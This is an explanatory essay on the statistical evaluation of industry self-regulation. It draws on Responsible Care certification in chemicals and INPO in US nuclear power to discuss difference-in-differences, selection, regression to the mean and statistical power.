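Studying this rule change has an advantage over studying the effects of joining. Most members had joined long before anybody proposed certification, so they can't have joined because they expected to do well in the audits. But the timing of the change wasn't random. If members' progress had stalled before 2002 while non-members kept improving, a later difference between the two groups might not be due to the new rule.

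The comparison also measures only the effect of adding certification, not whether Responsible Care as a whole works. If the programme had lowered every member's emissions by the same 10 units every year since 1990, that reduction would be present both before and after 2005 and would cancel out. Before certification, the programme already had codes, annual self-assessments and, since 1996, a voluntary review by other companies in which more than 60% of members took part. A finding that certification added nothing would therefore not contradict the finding in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that the earlier programme had reduced accidents, or the same researchers' finding that it had not reduced pollution.

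### Did certification reduce emissions?

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. A preliminary version with 935 plants, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), gives the estimates behind a similar conclusion, and even their sign depends on the scale.

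The draft first compares simple averages of the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, in pounds and in logarithms. The percentages below follow from those averages:

| | Before 2005 | From 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, average pounds | 190,000 | 120,000 | −37% |
| Non-members, average pounds | 98,000 | 80,000 | −18% |
| Members, average logarithm | 9.289 | 8.674 | −46% |
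| Non-members, average logarithm | 6.649 | 5.959 | −50% |

Members improved by about 58,000 pounds more than non-members, a highly significant difference. When the change was measured in logarithms, which measure proportional change, members improved slightly less than non-members, and the difference was not significant.

The two scales give different results because a few very large plants dominate the average in pounds. Over the whole period, the average member plant released about 162,000 pounds a year, but the median released under 16,000. The logarithm gives every plant equal weight, so it is closer to what happened at a typical plant. But Vidovic and colleagues had to add one pound to every total to deal with zeros, so a plant that goes from 100 pounds to none counts for about as much as one that goes from 10 million to 100,000.

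They then added fixed effects for each plant and year, and controls such as the number of government inspections. The confidence intervals below follow from their standard errors:

| Scale | Estimated effect of certification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds per plant a year | −27,600 | −57,500 to +2,300 |
| Percentage, from logarithms | +5% | −12% to +26% |

Neither estimate is significant at the 5% level. A modest difference in trend could account for the promising estimate in pounds. The midpoints of the two periods are 7.5 years apart, so members' emissions would have to fall by only about 3,700 pounds a year more than non-members', or about 2% of an average member plant's emissions. The percentage estimate is compatible with both a useful cut of 10% and a substantial increase.

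Some of the controls may also have hidden part of any effect. Two of them were the parent company's total emissions in the previous year and the plant's share of that total, which together largely determine the plant's own emissions that year. If certification had cut a plant's emissions in 2006, the controls for 2007 would already include the cut, and the estimated effect of certification would mainly reflect any further reduction.

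Companies chose whether to belong to Responsible Care, and Vidovic and colleagues tried two ways to correct for this. In the first, they estimated each plant's probability of being in the programme and used it to calculate the inverse Mills ratio, which represents the unrecorded reasons for joining, assuming those reasons follow a bell curve. Adding this term barely changed the results.

The second correction used instruments, including the number and emissions of the company's other plants, and gave badly wrong results in the draft. One version implied that certification had cut emissions in 2005 by 7.1 million pounds per plant, more than 40 times what an average member plant released. The published article also uses instruments to deal with selection, and reports no discernible effect across a variety of models. That agreement is useful only if the individual estimates are precise enough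 for differences between them to be detectable.

### Did certification prevent accidents?

Li and colleagues applied the same design to accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. Their published article covers 10,315 observations from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and reports a statistically insignificant effect.

Li and colleagues' 2014 version, which has a larger sample of 20,281 observations from 1,460 facilities, shows the size of the uncertainty most clearly. They estimated that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.44 to an increase of 0.62. Members had 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period, so the result is consistent with certification preventing about half of members' accidents or increasing them by about three-quarters.

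The raw counts show why. Member plants had 32 accidents in the ten years before 2005 (3.2 a year) and 23 in the six years from 2005 (3.8 a year). Non-members had 5.9 a year before 2005 and 6.0 a year after. One or two more or fewer accidents a year would change this comparison.

For the smaller, published sample, Li and colleagues' appendix also gives estimates for the number of people hurt:

| Outcome, per 100 plants a year | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
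|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −4.1 | −11.5 to +3.3 |
| Hospitalisations | −4.1 | −11.9 to +3.7 |

Both estimates favour certification, and both are compatible with no effect or some harm.

The 2014 paper nevertheless concludes that certification put no extra pressure on members to improve safety, perhaps because safety already paid for itself, but the evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. The paper also contrasts accidents with emissions, which an early version of Vidovic and colleagues' study had found to fall after certification. From this contrast, Li and colleagues inferred that certification helps where a programme is failing and adds little where it already works. Later versions of the emissions study did not confirm the fall on which this inference relied.

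Li and colleagues also found no effect when they corrected for self-selection, but one of the corrected estimates had a standard error of 11.8 accidents per plant a year. That estimate was so imprecise that it would have been statistically insignificant whatever effect certification had.

### Who was certified, and when?

Both studies treat every member plant as certified from the start of 2005, but companies had known about the requirement since 2002 and could start preparing then. Suppose preparation delivered the whole benefit, a cut of 9 units, from the start of 2003. Two of the nine years from 1996 to 2004 would then include the cut, so the "before" average would be 2 units too low and the study would find an effect of −7 instead of −9.

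If plants waited for the auditor before improving, the error would be in the same direction. Phillips wrote in 2006 that more than 50 company headquarters and about 100 facilities had certificates, and she expected about 300 facility certificates by the end of 2007. If a third of plants improved at the end of each year from 2005 to 2007, only two-thirds of the plant-years from 2005 to 2010 would include the benefit, so a cut of 9 units would look like a cut of 6.

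Researchers could avoid both errors by leaving out 2002–2007 and comparing 1996–2001 with 2008–2010. But the midpoints of the two periods would then be 10.5 years apart, so any difference in trend would bias the estimate 40% more than in the original comparison. There would also be fewer accidents to count. Reporting both comparisons would be sensible.

Some companies may have left the association to avoid the audits. Li and colleagues could not track departures properly, because the association refused repeated requests for its membership records for 2002 to 2004. They assumed that companies on both the 2001 and 2005 lists had stayed throughout, and they excluded data after 2001 for companies that had disappeared by 2005. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues counted companies as members only if they later obtained certification.

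These choices keep the groups distinct, but they also remove the companies that might have responded worst. Suppose that 80 of 100 members stay and each cuts emissions by 10 units, while the other 20 leave and each emits 10 units more. A study of only those that stayed finds an effect of −10, but the rule's average effect on the original 100 is −6. An association deciding whether to impose audits needs the second number, which researchers could estimate by keeping every company that belonged in 2001 in the member group, whether or not it later left.

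Certification also came with other changes. The 2002 overhaul required companies to publish performance data, and the new management system included security measures that the association had adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If emissions had fallen, publication might have been the reason. Security work might also have taken up managers' time and so hidden a benefit from the audits. A comparison of members with non-members can't separate these effects, because members got all the changes at about the same time.

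Government inspectors may have treated members differently too. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. They focused on planned inspections because only these are not triggered by a plant's current performance. If this lighter treatment was the same before and after 2005, it does not affect a comparison of the two periods. If inspectors relaxed further because they trusted the new certificates, some of the benefit of the private audits may only have made up for weaker public inspection.

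Controlling for the number of inspections removes the part of the rule's effect that works through inspections. That makes sense for testing whether audits help at a given level of government enforcement, but not for testing whether the rule made workers safer overall.

### Non-members can change too

Difference-in-differences assumes that the rule did not affect non-members, but there are several reasons to doubt this. Any organisation could seek certification to RC14001, one of the two standards that members could choose. RC14001 also required certified companies to train their business partners. It was built on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that already involved outside audits, so some of the comparison plants treated as uncertified may have been audited too.

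If improvements spread from members to non-members, the study will underestimate the programme's effect, as a simple comparison of the two groups would. In the first example, non-members' emissions fell by 10 units. If 3 of those units came from copying members, the true effect on members would be −13, but the estimate would be −10.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed its self-regulatory programme. If an accident frightens the whole industry into improving, it biases the comparison between members and non-members only when the two groups respond differently, for example because the members are famous companies with more to lose.

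Researchers can look for copying by comparing non-members that sell to or buy from members with non-members that have no such ties. If practices spread through business relationships, the plants with ties should change more. A second comparison group from another industry would be further from the programme's influence, but its emissions would also be less likely to follow the same trend.

### When firms join at different dates

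Both studies use a single date for all members, so they avoid a problem that affects many studies of programmes that firms join one by one. Researchers usually analyse such programmes with one regression that has a fixed effect for each firm and each year. That regression can give a wrong estimate even if trends are parallel.

Two invented firms would each emit 100 units a year without a programme. The programme cuts a firm's emissions by 10 units in its first year and by 30 in its second.

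| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, joins in year 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Beech, joins in year 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

In year 2, Ash's emissions fall by 10 while Beech's stay the same, so comparing the two correctly gives an effect of −10. In year 3, Beech joins and its emissions fall by 10, but Ash's emissions fall by 20 because the programme is still taking effect there. Joining therefore appears to have raised Beech's emissions by 10 relative to Ash's. The regression averages the −10 and the +10 and gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the programme cut each firm's emissions in every year the firm belonged to it.

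*Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that the standard regression is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these. Comparisons that use firms that have already joined as the comparison group are misleading unless the programme's effect is immediate and constant, which is rare for safety programmes. King and Lenox's fixed-effects estimates may have this problem, because companies that had belonged since the start helped to set the trend against which later joiners were judged.

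Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, proposed a way to avoid these comparisons. For each group of firms that joined in year g, researchers calculate

effect in year t = (joiners' change from year g − 1 to year t) − (change over the same years among firms that had not joined by year t).

They then average the results, using weights they choose openly. In the example, this gives −10 for Ash in year 2 and visibly leaves year 3 without an estimate, because by then no firm is left outside the programme.

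If researchers used each company's actual certification date between 2005 and 2007, they would need a method like this. They would also bring back some self-selection, since the best-prepared companies could choose to certify first.

Newer estimators can't make up for a weak design, so a good comparison group is likely to matter more in an evaluation of self-regulation than the choice among those estimators. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 49 political science studies with several of them. The results were usually similar in direction to the originals but much more variable. Many of the studies had little evidence for parallel trends, and many had too little data once the analysis allowed for varying effects and for departures from parallel trends.

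### How wrong could parallel trends be?

Researchers used to test whether trends differed before a rule and, if they found no difference, treat the trends as parallel. In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) instead ask how far the trends would have to diverge to overturn the result, and use the years before the rule to judge how much divergence is plausible.

Suppose that before a rule, the gap between members and non-members never changed by more than 4 units from one year to the next. After the rule, the estimated effect is −10. Let M be the largest yearly divergence that the researcher allows after the rule, as a multiple of that 4. Before any allowance for chance, the true effect k years into the rule then lies within

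−10 ± 4 × M × k.

| M | First year | Sixth year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (trends exactly parallel) | −10 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −12 to −8 | −22 to +2 |
| 1 | −14 to −6 | −34 to +14 |
| 2 | −18 to −2 | −58 to +38 |

In the first year, the conclusion that the rule cut emissions holds unless the trends diverge at least 2.5 times as fast as their previous maximum. By the sixth year, it no longer holds even if they diverge at half that maximum, because the divergence can build up every year. The table gives results for different values of M, so readers can use the value they think is right.

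In Vidovic and colleagues' draft, members' and non-members' average emissions moved roughly in parallel until 2008. Then members' emissions fell faster while non-members' rose, and the estimated effect of certification was largest in 2010, its sixth year. This is the most encouraging sign in the draft, and certification may have needed that long to work. But the financial crisis arrived at the same time, and the large plants that dominate members' emissions may have cut production more than the smaller plants outside the programme.

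## What can be measured when every firm is a member?

Matching, instrumental variables and difference-in-differences all need firms outside the programme for comparison. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every US utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980. INPO states on its website that every holder of a licence to build or run a commercial plant has remained a member, and it now has 22 members. Evaluators would face the same problem with an AI safety body that every large developer joined.

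The federal regulator, the NRC, also tightened its rules in the year after the Three Mile Island accident. Its action plan emphasised redesigned control rooms and more training for operators. The NRC then inspected plants more closely and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events, and in the late 1980s this monitoring led several plants to shut down for years. INPO grew to more than 400 employees by 1985. Besides evaluating plants, it accredited their training programmes and told each utility what had gone wrong at the others.

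Utilities responded by expanding their training. They had 12 full control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, and their training staff grew eightfold in a decade, while the number of plants grew by two-thirds. But a utility that bought a simulator may have been trying to satisfy INPO, the NRC or both.

### The usual before-and-after claim

In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, gives the usual evidence that INPO works and concludes that "self regulation works". In the 1980s a typical plant had a capacity factor of 63%, meaning that it generated 63% of what it would have produced at full power all year. It also had seven automatic scrams a year (emergency shutdowns triggered by the plant's safety systems). By 2011 a typical plant had a capacity factor of 91% and no automatic scrams.

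The rise in capacity is weak evidence for this, because reactors improved in most of the world. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) puts the average capacity factor worldwide at 62% in the 1970s and 82% in 2009–2018, a rise of about 19 percentage points, compared with 28 in Wallace's figures. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and the world average includes American plants, but much of the American improvement might have happened without INPO.

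American plants also had a new commercial reason to run for longer. From the 1990s, some utilities sold their reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Benson cites a study by Davis and Wolfram which found that output at these reactors rose by 10% relative to reactors that were not sold. Capacity is also a poor measure of safety. The average refuelling stop fell from 80 days in 1997 to 33 in 2017, which raised output whether or not it made an accident less likely.

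Scrams are a better proxy, but Wallace's starting figure of seven looks high. The data that David and colleagues collected on 47 older plants imply about 4.5 scrams per plant a year in 1980–85 and about 2 in 1986–91. Wallace's figure may be higher because many plants opened in the 1980s, and new plants shut down often while their crews test and adjust the equipment. If his figure includes those plants, part of the later fall came from new plants getting past their first year.

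Utilities would also want fewer scrams even if nobody inspected them, because recovering from even a very simple one costs roughly $10 million, as INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho. Camacho mentions a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. Modelling can be used to estimate what would have happened without INPO, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how utilities would have behaved.

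### Counting shutdowns while the reactor runs

David and colleagues made a more careful before-and-after comparison. They studied the 47 US plants of more than 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976, and followed them until 1991. Their data consist of 5,349 operating spells, each lasting from a reactor's startup to its next shutdown.

The outcome was unplanned outages, which usually result from equipment failure or operator error. About 71% of these outages began with a scram. A scram at high power severely stresses equipment, which can cause further failures. It also relies on safety systems that sometimes fail, and crews who experience frequent scrams may stop following emergency procedures.

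The simplest measure is unplanned outages per plant-year, but a plant that is idle all year has none, however dangerous it would be to run. The better denominator is exposure, which here is the time the reactor was running. The choice of denominator mattered because the plants ran about 75% of the time in 1976–79 and only about two-thirds of the time afterwards.

The first two rows below are calculated from the study's published averages, and the third gives its main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals:

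| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned outages per plant-year | 7.6 | 5.0 (65% of the first period) | 2.8 (37%) |
| Unplanned outages per year of running | 10.2 | 7.5 (74%) | 4.2 (41%) |
| Hazard of an unplanned outage | 100% | 80% (73% to 87%) | 51% (46% to 56%) |

The hazard is the risk of an unplanned outage at a given moment, among reactors that have kept running until then. If 100 reactors have each run for 30 days and two have an unplanned outage the next day, the hazard on that day is 2%. The hazard falls quickly in the first days after a restart, stays fairly level, and then rises if the reactor runs for a very long time. It also tends to be higher after a long repair than after a brief stop. Two periods can therefore have different outage rates just because the reactors were at different points in this cycle.

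David and colleagues allowed for this with a Cox proportional hazards model:

hazard after t days = baseline(t) × plant's factor in that period × factor for the kind of spell.

The baseline can take any shape but is the same for every plant. The last factor depends on the time since refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year. Each time a reactor fails, the model compares it with the other reactors that had run for at least as long. If a plant fails much more often than these comparisons predict, its factor is high.

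Nearly a third of the spells ended in a planned outage, for example to refuel. If a reactor stopped to refuel after 200 days, we know it ran for 200 days without failing, but not when it would have failed. The model uses those 200 days and then drops the spell, which statisticians call censoring.

Each estimate in the last row of the table is the average of the plants' proportional changes, so a few plants with many outages cannot dominate it. By this measure the improvement is smaller than in the simple rates, and more of it comes after 1985. The hazard fell by about 4% a year between the midpoints of the first two periods, and by about 7% a year between the midpoints of the last two.

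This acceleration is the study's best evidence that ordinary experience does not fully explain the improvement. Earlier research had found that nuclear plants improve with age but that the improvement slows sharply after about ten years. These plants were reaching or had passed that age, yet their improvement sped up.

Even so, an unplanned outage is only a proxy for safety. Of the 47 plants, Three Mile Island Unit 1 had the lowest hazard of an outage before the accident, a quarter of the average. Yet it had the same flaw in a cooling-system valve as the reactor beside it, which melted.

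### INPO or the NRC?

The study's abstract credits the improvement to efforts led by the NRC. In the discussion, David and colleagues are more careful. They write that the NRC's and the utilities' reforms may plausibly have played a major role, and that their results cannot settle how much of the fall was due to them. The data contain no measure of what either body did at a particular plant, so

fall in the hazard = effect of INPO + effect of the NRC + everything else.

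The left-hand side is 49 percentage points, but the data are not enough to determine how much each of the three terms on the right contributes. INPO might account for nearly all of it or for none.

The acceleration after 1985 does not help separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both became stricter at around that time. Wallace recounts that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. Starting in 1984, the NRC made utilities report every event that set off a safety system, and the long shutdowns came a few years later.

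The two effects may not be separable, even in principle. A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. If utilities followed INPO's advice partly because they feared the NRC, the advice and the fear together had an effect that neither would have had alone. One could still ask what would happen if INPO closed and the NRC stayed the same, but no study of 1976–91 can answer that, because the NRC changed during those years.

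### Did the worst plants improve, or had they been unlucky?

Most of the largest later reductions in hazard were at the eight plants with the highest hazards in 1976–79. Of the 15 worst plants, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 best. David and colleagues take this as a second sign that the reforms worked, because INPO and the NRC would have concentrated on the worst plants.

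Regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern. Imagine two plants that both average eight unplanned outages a year in the long run. In one year, luck gives the first plant 11 and the second 5. The next year both will probably be closer to eight, so the "bad" plant seems to improve and the "good" one seems to get worse, although neither has changed. On average,

later distance from the mean = r × earlier distance from the mean,

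where r is the share of the variation between plants that reflects lasting differences. If r is 1, luck plays no part, and if r is 0, last year's ranking is worthless.

David and colleagues consider this explanation highly implausible because only the exceptionally bad plants moved towards the average, while the exceptionally good ones stayed much the same. But the average fell by half, so a good plant that stayed the same also moved closer to it. Only three plants had a higher estimated hazard after 1985 than before the accident. All three had been among the six best, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

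The contrast between good and bad plants is also smaller in percentages. A plant that starts at a quarter of the average hazard cannot cut its hazard by the whole of the average, as some of the worst plants did. The plant-by-plant estimates imply that the hazard fell by almost 60% at the 15 worst plants and by about 40% at the 15 best. (This leaves out Browns Ferry 1, which never ran in the last period.)

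Luck could account for roughly half of that difference. The widths of the plants' confidence intervals suggest that about a sixth of the variation in 1976–79 was chance, which makes r about 0.83 with hazards on a log scale. This rough calculation leaves out temporary problems, such as a faulty pump that a plant would have replaced anyway. But the differences between plants were not all luck, since Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992), in *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, found that a plant's past record was the most consistent predictor of its later performance on most of the NRC's safety indicators.

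Regression to the mean doesn't threaten the main result. David and colleagues included every plant that met their rules on size and age, whether its record was good or bad, so there is no reason to expect the average to fall by chance. Regression to the mean is a much bigger problem for an evaluation that selects plants because they had a bad year, sends in a team and counts how many improve. Researchers can reduce the problem by using one set of years to identify the worst plants and a different set as the baseline, for example by ranking plants on 1976–77 and measuring improvement from 1978–79.

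### Substitutes for a comparison group

Without non-members, researchers have to find the counterfactual somewhere else. Four substitutes are available in principle:

| Substitute | Data it needs | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in other countries | Reliability of each reactor, from before 1979 | International Atomic Energy Agency, partly restricted |
| Synthetic control | The same, for several countries over many years before 1979 | International Atomic Energy Agency, partly restricted |
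| Differences in how intensively INPO reviewed its members | Dates, length and results of INPO's visits | INPO, confidential |
| Interrupted time series | US outages and running time, month by month | NRC, public |

How well the American system compares with those abroad depends heavily on which country researchers choose. Benson reports that US reactors lost 1.9% of their possible output to unplanned problems in 2009–2018, compared with 4.6% worldwide, 8.9% in France, 1.7% in Finland and 1.5% in South Korea. An earlier study found French reactors more reliable than American ones and credited France's standard designs and single national utility.

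Countries also differ in their reactor designs and electricity markets, and INPO has some influence on foreign plants. Gallier reports that INPO and the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators work with plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. The years just after 1979 might therefore make a cleaner comparison than recent ones.

Synthetic control makes the choice of country less arbitrary. Researchers look for a weighted combination of other countries that matches the US record before INPO existed, then use the same combination to estimate what would have happened afterwards. In an invented example, the figures are unplanned outages per year of running:

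| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 5 |
| Country A | 12 | 9 |
| Country B | 6 | 3 |
| Two-thirds A + one-third B | 10 | 7 |

The estimated effect is 5 − 7 = −2, whereas the before-and-after comparison gives −5. A match on one average could easily be a coincidence, so the method needs a long earlier record in which the combination rises and falls with the US, but few countries had many reactors for long before 1979. To judge whether −2 could be chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each of the other countries, as if that country had started the programme. With only nine others, the US would have a 1 in 10 chance of showing the most extreme result even if the programme had no effect.

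International comparisons also can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both are American. Even a comparison with a perfectly weighted synthetic United States would measure their combined effect, along with that of anything else specific to the country after 1979.

Comparing INPO's members with each other could separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. If INPO reviewed some plants more often or more thoroughly than others, while the NRC treated them alike, researchers could test whether the heavily reviewed plants improved more. But INPO probably spends more time at plants in trouble. Those plants would look worse because of the problems that drew INPO's attention, and would then tend to improve through regression to the mean, whether or not the reviews helped.

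Comparing plants by the dates of their routine visits is a fairer test. If a fixed schedule sets the timing of the two-yearly evaluations, a plant that has just been visited should otherwise resemble one that is still waiting. Fewer outages at the visited plants over the following months would then be evidence that visits help. The comparison would miss any benefit of expecting a visit, because every member expects one.

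INPO's confidentiality prevents outsiders from carrying out most of this research. They can get data on outcomes, since Nichols and colleagues used only public data, including scrams, significant events, safety-system failures and workers' radiation exposure at each plant. But they also need to know what INPO did and when. INPO's *New Nuclear* says that INPO gives its performance data and benchmarks to members. INPO could run the test itself, or release the dates of its visits without the scores. The dates would be enough to compare visited plants with those still waiting, and would reveal much less about any utility's failings than a report would.

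An interrupted time series needs nothing from INPO. Researchers fit a trend to the years before a programme, continue it into the years afterwards and measure how far the actual record departs from it:

outage rate = a + b × year + c × after + d × years since the start,

where "after" is 0 before the programme and 1 from then on, and "years since the start" stays at 0 until it begins. The number c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the yearly trend. For a programme like INPO, which took years to build up, d matters more. It is also the harder of the two to estimate, since it depends on continuing the old trend for a decade. David and colleagues' data begin in 1976, which leaves only about four years before the reforms. Monthly figures would reduce the noise, but they could not show whether the trend would have bent anyway.

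The method can rule out causes whose timing doesn't fit. For example, the sale of reactors in the 1990s cannot explain an improvement in 1986. But the method cannot rule out the NRC's action plan, which came within months of INPO's founding.

### What changed in 2026

The start-ups outside INPO seem to provide the comparison group missing since 1980. In April 2026, INPO's programme for suppliers included 11 reactor vendors, and Camacho found that several start-ups were undecided about joining or reluctant to do so. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme, possibly within the year.

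Some of these companies now have working reactors. Aalo's reactor was the fourth to start a self-sustaining chain reaction under the government's push, after those of Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). Oklo's followed in August, the fifth of the summer, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026). None of the five companies was among the 11 vendors on INPO's April list.

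They would still be a poor comparison group. Antares ran its first test at zero power (World Nuclear News, *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme*), so the test provides almost no evidence of how often the reactor would fail in service. The designs in the government's pilot programme include one of 200 watts and another of about 250 kilowatts of heat, according to slides from the NRC, whereas every plant in David and colleagues' study could generate more than 200 megawatts of electricity. Some of the new reactors use molten salt or liquid sodium, so even a "scram" may involve different equipment and dangers.

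The pilot reactors also have a different purpose and overseer. NucNet's *Advanced Reactors* describes the programme as a stimulus to research and development, and the Department of Energy authorises the tests. Comparing them with INPO's members would therefore again mix the effect of INPO with that of the NRC. Self-selection would also be a problem, and companies that stay out can still follow INPO's practices. Aalo's adviser said the company would keep using INPO's best practices.

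TerraPower joined INPO in July, but it cannot provide a before-and-after comparison because it will have been a member for years before its first plant has any record of outages. TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) says it joined as an operating member to support that plant, in Wyoming, which it expects to finish in 2030. A company that ran several similar commercial reactors under an NRC licence before joining would be a more useful case, but none exists yet.

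A change at the NRC may be more informative. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections at existing plants partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is strong. If the NRC cuts inspections while INPO carries on as before, one will have changed without the other, which is unusual. A rise in outages or safety-system failures would then suggest that INPO cannot replace the lost inspections. If outages and failures stayed level, INPO might be making up for the lost inspections, or those inspections might have been preventing very little.

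## How long must an evaluation wait, and how many events does it need?

If the NRC cuts its inspections, any damage may take years to show up in the outage figures. The benefits of a self-regulation programme can take just as long to appear. After a firm joins, it has to put the rules into practice, its workers have to change what they do, the change has to reduce the harm, and the reduction has to show up in the data.

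Suppose a chemical company joins a programme in January 2000 and takes two years to introduce new maintenance procedures. Its crews need another year to follow them routinely. Pipes that corroded before then keep failing until 2005, and the accident figures for 2005 come out in 2006. A researcher who evaluates the programme in 2005 will probably find no effect, because the data end before the better maintenance could have made much difference.

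The delays vary a great deal. Responsible Care gave its members until the end of 1999 to implement codes it had adopted in 1989. A guard on a machine protects the next worker who reaches into it, but a cut in emissions of a carcinogen may take decades to reduce cancer. In a letter to the NRC, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that performance indicators can lag behind a nuclear plant's actual performance by months or even years (included in Taylor's *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, 1989). For this reason, INPO relied mainly on visits to the plants.

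Researchers can often date the early steps separately, which helps them tell a slow programme from an ineffective one. Audit records show when a firm introduced the procedures, and site visits show whether crews follow them.

### Effects year by year

An event-study graph shows the estimated effect for each year before and after firms join. The standard equation, which *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) gives in more formal notation, is

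outcome = firm's constant + calendar year's constant + β(k) + noise,

where k is the number of years since the firm joined. Researchers set β(−1) to zero, which makes the last year before joining the baseline. β(3) is then the change in members' outcomes between that baseline and three years after joining, minus the change among non-members over the same period. If trends were parallel, the values before joining should be close to zero, so the graph also serves as a check on that assumption, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains.

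A single before-and-after average hides the timing. These are the effects of three invented programmes on their members' emissions:

| Years since joining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady programme | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Delayed programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −12 | −18 | −6 |
| Fading programme | −18 | −12 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

All three programmes have the same average, but the delayed programme's effect is still growing, while the fading one has stopped working. If the study had ended after the first three columns, the averages would have been −6, 0 and −12, and the fading programme would have looked best.

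When firms join at different dates, only the earliest joiners have been members long enough to supply the last points on the graph, so a late improvement may reflect how those firms differ from the others. The standard equation can also mix up the effects of different years if early and late joiners respond differently. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) describes Sun and Abraham's result that the estimates for the years before joining may then differ from zero even if trends are parallel.

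Newer methods avoid this problem, but their graphs can mislead readers who are used to the old ones, as Roth (2024) shows in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*. Suppose a programme does nothing, and members' emissions fall by 2 units a year more than non-members' both before and after they join. The traditional graph measures every year against the last year before joining. Some newer software does this only for the years after joining, and compares each earlier year with the one before it:

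| Years since joining | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional graph | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Some newer graphs | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The traditional graph is a straight line, so the reader can see that the trend began before the programme. The newer graph is flat until firms join and then turns downwards, as it would if the programme worked. Using the same baseline for every year removes this false turn.

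### How many accidents are enough?

Each point on such a graph depends on roughly one year of events. Serious accidents are so rare that even an average over many years may be too uncertain to be useful. Before starting a study, researchers can calculate its statistical power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. They usually aim for 80%.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran recorded 1.59 accidents per 100 plant-years among members of Responsible Care. Suppose that plants have this rate without a programme, and that a programme would cut it by 25%, to about 1.19. In a simple Poisson model, accidents happen independently of one another and at a constant rate. The number of plant-years needed in each group is then about

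n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)²,

where r₀ and r₁ are the accident rates without and with the programme. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from asking for 80% power. With r₀ = 0.0159 and r₁ = 0.0119, n is about 13,800.

The accident study had 7,929 member plant-years, or 57% of that number, collected over 14 years. At that pace, about 566 plants a year, members would take this long to supply enough data:

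| Fall in accidents | Plant-years needed in each group | Expected accidents without and with the programme | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 47 and 24 | 5 |
| 25% | 13,800 | 220 and 165 | 24 |
| 10% | 93,800 | 1,491 and 1,342 | 166 |

The study also had 15,851 non-member plant-years, which partly make up for the shortage of members. With groups of these sizes, the simple model gives about 71% power to detect a 25% fall, but it assumes that members and non-members would have had the same accident rate without the programme.

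Correcting for self-selection makes an estimate much less precise. In the simple model, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.16 accidents per 100 plants a year. The standard error of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's corrected estimate was 1.1. With a standard error that large, a study has 80% power only if the true effect is at least about 3.1 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly twice members' actual accident rate.

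An evaluation needs more data when a programme takes time to work. If a programme cuts accidents by 25% but only from its fourth year, the average fall over six years is 12.5%, and detecting that takes about 59,000 plant-years in each group. It is better to leave out the first three years and collect 13,800 plant-years from the later ones. Researchers should decide which years to leave out before they see the results, so that they can't drop years that weaken the conclusion they want.

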